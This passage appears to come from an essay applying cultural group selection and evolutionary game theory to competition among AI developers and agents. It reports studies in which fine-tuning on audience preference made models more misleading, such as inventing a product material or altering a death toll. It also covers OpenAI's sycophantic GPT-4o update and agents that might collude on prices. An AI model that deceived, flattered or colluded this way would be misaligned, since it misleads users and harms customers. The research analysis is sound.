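Let F be the fraction of variation in a trait that lies between groups. F is 0 when the groups are alike and 1 when everyone within a group is the same but the groups differ. For the two villages, F is 0.36. If a cooperator gives up c to produce a benefit b that the group shares, cooperation spreads when Fb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with F in place of relatedness.

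In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared how much neighbouring groups differ in their genes and in their culture. They concluded that selection between large groups is more plausible for culture than for genes. Migration and marriage mix the genes of neighbouring peoples, but a newcomer can learn the local norms, so cultural differences can survive a lot of movement.

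*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reports a field study that measured F for 49 cultural traits among 759 people from the Turkana and other ethnic groups. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the rule above to the study's averages.

| Groups compared | F | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clans, and territorial sections of the Turkana | 0.002 to 0.058 | 17 to 500 |
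| Ethnic groups that speak different languages | 0.087 to 0.215 | 4.7 to 11.5 |

Competition between ethnic groups could therefore support norms with a large shared benefit, such as defending one another's herds, while competition between clans would support very little.

Punishment inside a group makes these requirements easier to meet. If a band shames people who don't share, sharing puts a person at less of a disadvantage overall. If shaming reduces c from 1 to 0.1, even an F of 0.058 is enough when b is above about 1.7. The theory then depends partly on the kind of enforcement Boehm described.

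Critics can point out that selection between groups is slow when groups rarely break up, and that imitation removes the differences between groups that it needs. Reciprocity and partner choice could also explain some of the same cooperation. Greater differences between groups don't always help. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* calls altruism an extreme test because it sets individuals' interests directly against their group's. Other traits can work differently.

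### Trust in competing firms

Richerson et al. (2016) reviewed the evidence and acknowledged that there were too few quantitative studies to judge the theory precisely. *The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) tested it on modern companies, which compete, fail and copy one another much faster than tribes do. If the theory is right, people in more competitive industries should work among more cooperative colleagues and come to trust others more.

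They first compared 614 American workers in 107 industries, measuring competition by the share of sales that did not go to the 50 largest firms. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, workers were 1.9 points more likely to say that people can usually be trusted. The share was about 1 per cent for chocolate makers and 87 per cent for used-car dealers, so the trend predicts that people who sell used cars would be about 16 points more likely to say this than people who make chocolate.

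Trusting people might choose competitive industries, so the researchers also looked at changes over time. American states loosened their banking rules in different years. The looser rules made loans easier to get and led to more new firms and more closures. Trust hardly changed for three years, then began to rise. In ProSocial World's *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (2021), Henrich puts the average increase after about a decade at over 12 percentage points.

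Francois and colleagues followed 6,447 workers in Germany, some of whom changed industry. Workers became more trusting when they moved to a more competitive industry and less trusting when they moved to a less competitive one. Moving from an industry with three equal firms to one with four raised a worker's chance of trusting people by about 4 percentage points.

Finally, they ran an experiment in Paris. Two players each received 10 euros per round and chose how much to put into a shared pool, which grew by half before they divided it equally. A player therefore got back only 75 cents for each euro contributed. Players changed partners every round. In the competitive version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair.

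| | No competition | Competition between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical contribution at the start** | About €2 | Just under €5 |
| **Typical contribution in later rounds** | Falls below €1 | Mostly above €6 |
| **Players who said afterwards that people can be trusted** | 51% | 67% |

Players' trust rose as much when they saw generous rivals as when they had generous partners, even though generous rivals cost them money. The players seem to have been learning what people are like, not just feeling pleased about their winnings.

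These results make it hard to claim that competition always makes people selfish. They are weaker evidence for cultural group selection, because nobody in the experiment replaced a losing group or copied a winning one. The rules also gave selfish players a reason to contribute. If the other three players each put in 10 euros, a player who does the same ends up with 15, but one who puts in 9 loses the pool and keeps only 1. The trust question mainly measures what people expect of others, so someone could answer yes without valuing cooperation for its own sake.

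Competition has had the opposite effect in other experiments. Bauernschuster, Falck and Große (2010) had players compete to entrust money to a partner, and the partners became less trustworthy. The researchers suggest that the partners saw the money as a bid and felt they owed nothing for it. In contrast, Huck, Ruchala and Tyran found in *Competition Fosters Trust* that competition almost eliminated cheating in a market where buyers discovered a product's quality only after paying, as long as the buyers also had some information about the sellers. Whether competition encourages honesty seems to depend on what the people choosing can find out.

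### What do AI developers compete over?

If we treat each AI developer as a group, the two-level Price equation gives us three things to check: whether developers differ in how cooperative their systems are, whether those differences last, and whether more cooperative systems make their developers more successful.

Differences between developers may not last long. Researchers take their methods with them when they change companies, and developers train on much of the same public text. Developers also imitate popular products and sometimes train on one another's outputs. If imitation halved every developer's distance from the industry average, the variance between developers would fall to a quarter, and competition between them would have a quarter of the effect. Imitation can still spread a good practice quickly if other developers correctly identify why the leader succeeded, but they might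 copy its friendly tone and miss its honesty.

Customers, investors and regulators decide which developers succeed. Customers notice whether an answer is useful and pleasant, investors look at growth, and regulators mostly learn about failures that become public. None of them can easily see whether a model would keep an agreement when it could get away with breaking it.

It also matters whom the system cooperates with. In the Paris experiment, competition rewarded players for helping their own partner, often at the rival pair's expense. A company similarly benefits when its AI agents work well with its staff and each other, but not necessarily when they are fair to competitors or the public. Many of the human players apparently drew conclusions about people in general from what they saw, but an AI agent might learn to be loyal only to its own company.

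### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when market success directly shapes a model. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini said what they thought of both and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred.

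In the variant shown here, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the audience liked the trained and original models equally. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for claims that the source material didn't support.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
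| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The training also increased populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not give the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

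Deception doesn't seem to have caused most of the success, although El and Zou describe this as a trade-off between success and safety. The win rate of Llama's sales pitches rose by almost 6 percentage points after training, while the share that misled customers rose by only 0.3 points, so better writing must account for most of the gain. Qwen's pitches became more misleading without selling noticeably better. The results suggest that the models became more dishonest because nothing in the training penalised dishonesty, which would make it easier to remove than if they needed it to win.

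When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches, the participants also preferred the trained model's, choosing it in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). But neither the simulated audience nor these participants received the product, so they couldn't complain or shop elsewhere next time.

Repeat business could change the result. Suppose an honest seller wins 50 of every 100 customers and a dishonest one wins 56. Each customer normally comes back five more times, but a share d of the dishonest seller's customers discover the lie and never return. The honest seller makes 50 × 6 = 300 sales. The dishonest one makes 56 × (6 − 5d), which is less than 300 when d is above about 13 per cent. A buyer will soon notice that a watch case isn't silicone, but someone who gets subtly bad advice from a chatbot may never find out, so repeat business would do less to favour honest advice.

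### When customers like the wrong thing

Even well-informed customers may reward a trait that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. The update had also done well in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

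The case offers evidence both for and against the view that competition favours cooperative systems. Users' immediate reactions favoured flattery, and OpenAI's own tests failed to stop it. But once people saw the pattern across many conversations, they complained, and the company reversed the change. The correction worked because the flattery was so obvious. A milder form might have pleased users without drawing complaints.

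Developers can also reject a model before customers see it. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI had strong rivals and could have sold the model, so competition doesn't force developers to release whatever they build. The company may have been concerned about harm or afraid of the consequences of a public failure. Either motive would select against the behaviour that the tests revealed, but not against a model that behaved well only during the tests.

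How much a developer loses by delaying a risky model depends on what its rivals do. The developer bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit, as with the cooperators in the villages. Competition between groups would reward this restraint only if whole industries competed and the more careful ones did better. There are only a few national AI industries, and they may learn which approach is better only after a disaster that affects all of them. Agreements and laws seem more likely to encourage restraint than waiting for this kind of selection.

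AI developers both dropped and made safety commitments in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate the pace of progress and committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. A promise to admit evaluators is easier to keep under competition than a promise to pause, because a developer that keeps it is at less of a disadvantage when others break theirs.

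### Passing strategies from one generation of agents to the next

AI agents could also develop norms among themselves, without anyone changing their weights. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested this with models that are now well out of date. Twelve agents running on the same model started with 10 units each and met in random pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so giving could benefit the donor only through its reputation. The donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round and a little information about how the recipient's earlier partner had behaved.

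After the last round, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions, and the game began again. The researchers ran the game for ten generations, five times with each model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents became less generous. In the tenth generation, one GPT-4o agent planned to start by giving 6 per cent of its units, while one Claude agent planned to start with 62 per cent and give less to anyone who had been stingy.

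Claude agents learned to cooperate in only three of their five runs. Average donations in the first generation were between 50 and 54 per cent in those three runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. This small initial difference may have determined whether generosity was advantageous.

When the researchers let donors pay to take units away from a recipient, Claude agents did even better, though they used this punishment in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. The same option made Gemini agents, which used it in about 14 per cent of encounters, much poorer.

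The experiment didn't involve selection between groups, because agents survived by being richer than others in their own population. Selection may not have been the main cause of Claude's improvement, since new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from. This suggests that the model already tended to be generous, possibly because of its training.

The five Claude populations did meet some of the requirements for group selection. They differed, the differences lasted for generations, and the generous populations became much richer. Companies choosing between whole teams of agents would probably have copied the generous ones. Real markets would be messier, because agents running on different models would interact. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner later simulated competition between agents with different instructions and found that a deceptive population could be as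 stable as a cooperative one.

Vallinder and Hughes point out that cooperation between agents isn't always good for people. Agents that set prices for rival companies might learn to reward one another for keeping prices high, and customers would then pay more.

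## Can evolutionary stability predict the outcome of fast AI competition?

Claude agents became more generous over ten generations in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, but ten generations are too few to show where a population would end up. To work that out, biologists often look for a behaviour that, once common, could resist any rare alternative. They call this an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a concept John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. If competition among AI systems had a single ESS, we might be able to predict the outcome without knowing every step.

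### Testing three strategies

Let E(x, y) be the payoff that strategy x gets against strategy y. A common strategy, A, is an ESS if one of these conditions holds for each possible rare strategy, B:

1. A scores more against itself than B scores against A, so E(A, A) > E(B, A).
2. The two score the same against A, but A scores more against B than B scores against itself, so E(A, B) > E(B, B).

While B is rare, almost everyone plays A, so games against A matter most. The occasional games against B decide which strategy does better only if A and B do equally well against A.

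We can test three strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasts ten rounds on average, with the same payoffs as before. The table gives the total score of the strategy on the left.

| | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Always cooperating isn't an ESS, because a defector scores 50 against cooperators, who score only 30 with one another. Always defecting is stable against both unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat, because defectors score 10 with one another and neither of the other strategies scores more than 9 against them. Tit-for-tat resists defectors, but it ties with unconditional cooperators in every game, so it meets neither condition for an ESS.

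Because of this tie, unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance in a population that plays tit-for-tat. When their share is c, a rare defector averages 50c + 14(1 − c), which is more than 30 if c is above 44 per cent. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) modelled these three strategies in finite populations with mutation. Always defecting was the only strategy where a player would score lower by switching to either of the others, yet the populations cycled among all three.

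Even always defecting stops being an ESS if we add a strategy that defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. That strategy never cooperates with a defector or with a copy of itself, so it ties with always defecting in every game.

Defection and tit-for-tat are therefore both nearly stable, and which one prevails may depend on the population's initial mix of strategies. If these are the only two strategies, tit-for-tat does better than defection when its share is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent, and worse when its share is below that.

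The test for evolutionary stability also depends only on behaviour, so if one agent plays tit-for-tat out of fairness and another plays it out of calculation, neither can displace the other.

### Few players and large changes

Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, explain that the definition of evolutionary stability assumes an effectively infinite population whose members meet at random. It also assumes that new variants are rare, payoffs stay the same, and a better strategy has enough time to take over.

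AI developers can introduce a variant in large numbers from the start. A company whose agents made up 10 per cent of a market could pass the 6 per cent barrier by switching them all to tit-for-tat in one update. It could introduce a new way of cheating just as quickly. A strategy that can resist a few copies of a variant may not survive a million copies released on the same day.

There are also few leading developers. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, published in 2004 by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, models competition among N players. At each step, one player copies itself, and the copy replaces a random player. Players with higher scores are more likely to copy themselves. Eventually one player's descendants take over. A newcomer whose strategy had no effect on scores would have a 1/N chance of taking over this way, so selection favours a newcomer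 whose chance is higher.

In an infinite population of defectors, a few tit-for-tat players always die out. In a finite population, their number can grow by chance until they outscore the defectors. If scores only slightly affect which strategies are copied, selection favours a single tit-for-tat player when games are long enough.

| Number of players | Average rounds must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | Never favoured |
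| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| Very many | 3 |

With two players, tit-for-tat helps its only competitor. When scores matter more, tit-for-tat is also unlikely to spread in very large populations, because selection against the first few tit-for-tat players is too strong for luck to overcome.

A strategy can be favoured and still be unlikely to win. Suppose ten players play ten-round games, and each point adds 0.01 to a basic fitness of 0.99. By Nowak and colleagues' formula, a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors 11.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. A single defector takes over a population of tit-for-tat players 7.1 per cent of the time. If both kinds of newcomer keep arriving equally often, the population will spend about 62 per cent of its time playing tit-for-tat. But if only five tit-for-tat players ever arrive, one at a time,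 probably none of them will take over.

The number of players can reverse a prediction. In an example from Nowak and colleagues, two strategies are both evolutionarily stable in an infinite population. Selection protects only one of them from replacement when there are 12 players or fewer, and only the other when there are 53 or more.

### Stable states that populations rarely reach

A population may also never reach an ESS. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, illustrate this with a game in which a chick can beg its parent for food. The parent benefits from feeding only a needy chick, but a healthy chick wants the food too. If begging harms the chick enough, it is worthwhile only for a needy one, so the parent can trust the signal. This honest signaling is the game's only ESS.

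Yet in some cases, fewer than 20 per cent of random starting populations evolved honest begging. Populations were more likely to end up in states where begging gave the parent no information. Such states aren't ESSs, but they can last because a chick gains nothing by signalling to a parent that ignores it. Huttegger and Zollman conclude that an explanation of why honesty lasts is incomplete if the same model makes honesty unlikely to evolve.

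Honest communication among AI agents could similarly be stable but never emerge from competition. Developers could instead build it into every agent from the start. They would then mainly need to know whether it would last, which is the question stability analysis is best suited to.

### How long does a takeover take?

Suppose two variants compete and one has a constant growth advantage of s per generation. In the replicator equation, a standard model of selection, its share p changes at the rate

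dp/dt = s · p(1 − p).

The odds, p/(1 − p), then grow by a factor of eˢ each generation. Going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent raises the odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln(9,801)/s, or about 9.2/s, generations.

To compare this with AI development, we need an equivalent of a generation. One rough candidate is a change of lead on Epoch AI's capability index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 such changes between February 2024 and mid-2026.

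| Advantage per generation (s) | Generations to go from 1% to 99% | Share after 17 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 919 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 62% |
| 0.54 | 17 | 99% |

A variant would therefore need an s of about 0.54 to take over in 17 steps, so its odds would have to rise by 72 per cent at every step. With an s of 0.1, it would make up only about 5 per cent of the population after those 17 steps. Hendrycks's prediction that selection will favour selfish AI is about the long run, so it could be correct and still be a poor guide to the next few years.

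But a change of lead differs from a generation in important ways. People keep using older models after a new one takes the lead, so the population doesn't turn over. A model also takes the lead by doing well on benchmarks, whether or not it cooperates. Sometimes the old and new leaders come from the same company, as in April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro replaced its GPT-5.4 Pro at the top of Epoch AI's index.

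Agents can also pass on instructions and memories many times between changes in the lead. If they copied successful strategies every hour, 92 generations would take less than four days. A developer could change all its agents even faster with one update, but the result would then depend on the developer's decision rather than on a strategy gradually taking over.

### When the payoffs keep changing

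Fast copying brings a population to an equilibrium only if the payoffs stay the same for long enough, but AI systems may change the payoffs while they compete.

In a game that lasts n rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players score 3n each, while a defector scores 5 + (n − 1) against tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat resists defectors only when n is above 2. If AI agents became so good at finding new partners that the average relationship shortened from ten rounds to one and a half, tit-for-tat would no longer resist defectors, even though neither strategy had changed. A defector would score 5.5 against tit-for-tat, while two tit-for-tat players would score only 4.5 each.

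AI research could have a similar effect by making it easier to disable a rival. In the earlier example, a selfish player stopped cooperating once its chance of permanently disabling its partner passed 0.59. A population could spend years settling into cooperation below that threshold, and a new cyber capability could then raise the chance above it, removing a selfish player's reason to cooperate.

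Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026), in *Serious Games*, suggest that evolutionary game theory could help predict an equilibrium between humans and AI. They focus on three classic games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also mention a model by Skoulakis and colleagues in which the players, their environment and the game all change over time. But that model describes zero-sum competition, where one player's gain is always another's loss, so we can't use it to predict when cooperation would last.

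### Models of a race to build AI

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used evolutionary game theory to model developers racing to build a dominant AI system. Every developer can earn a little at each step, and the winner gets a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and work at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers skip them and work at a higher speed, v, but have a probability r of a disaster in which they lose everything they have earned. A third type of developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, much like tit-for-tat.

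In a short race, the prize matters so much that we can ignore other costs and earnings. A developer's score is its expected prize divided by the time the race takes. Two safe developers share the prize and score 0.5 each. If v is 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes in two thirds of the time a safe one needs. Against a safe developer, it scores 1.5(1 − r) and the safe one scores 0. Two unsafe developers score 0.75(1 − r) each.

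| Risk of disaster (r) | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Each of two unsafe developers | Each of two safe developers | Which strategy is an ESS? | Which does the model favour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.50 | Both | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.50 | Both | Safe |

At a risk of 60 per cent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by being unsafe but both would do better if both were safe. At 70 per cent, safe and unsafe development are both ESSs, yet selection in the model still favours unsafe development. A developer equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival averages 0.34 by being unsafe and only 0.25 by being safe. At this speed, Han and colleagues find that competition leads to unsafe development against the developers' shared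 interest whenever the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. The general range is from 1 − 1/v to 1 − 1/(3v), and it widens when more than two developers race.

Copying a rival's last move doesn't help in a short race, because a developer that starts safe falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up. In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the prize, and developers that stay safe or copy their rivals usually do better. Monitoring is then more important than speed, because developers caught being unsafe earn nothing in that round. In Han and colleagues' model, taking risks can still be better than developing safely when disasters are unlikely and faster progress brings larger benefits.

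These results depend on how the model represents learning. Its 100 simulated developers imitate more successful ones, following a rule from *Stochastic dynamics of invasion and fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006). With the setting Han and colleagues chose, a developer has about a 73 per cent chance of copying one that scores ten points higher. In the model, new strategies appear so rarely that the population never contains more than two at once, and the prizes and risks never change.

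Han and colleagues then calculate how common each strategy would be in the long run. Real developers may not get to learn from hundreds of races, because winning the first one could end the competition. The model also leaves out the possibility, which Han and colleagues acknowledge, that unsafe work might delay everyone, for example by damaging public trust in AI. And "safe" in the model means only that a developer takes precautions, so a safe developer could still build a system that doesn't value cooperation for its own sake.

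### What stability analysis can rule out

Stability analysis is more reliable for identifying arrangements that won't last. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defectors can exploit unconditional cooperators no matter how many rounds the game has. A plan that relied on AI agents cooperating with everyone, with no way to avoid or punish cheats, would therefore be fragile even if every agent started out kind. Fast copying increases the risk, because a few successful cheats could spread through the population within days.

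Huttegger and Zollman defend this use of the concept. They call ESS and similar tools indispensable for getting a basic understanding of a problem before studying how a population changes. A population at an ESS also returns to it after small disturbances in many models, including any in which higher-scoring strategies always grow faster.

But not every learning process works that way. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, prove that many plausible processes fail, in some games, to eliminate a strategy that scores less than another whatever the other players do. Unconditional cooperation is such a strategy in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Developers could also keep unconditional cooperators going under an ordinary learning process by restoring the original agents whenever cheats appeared.
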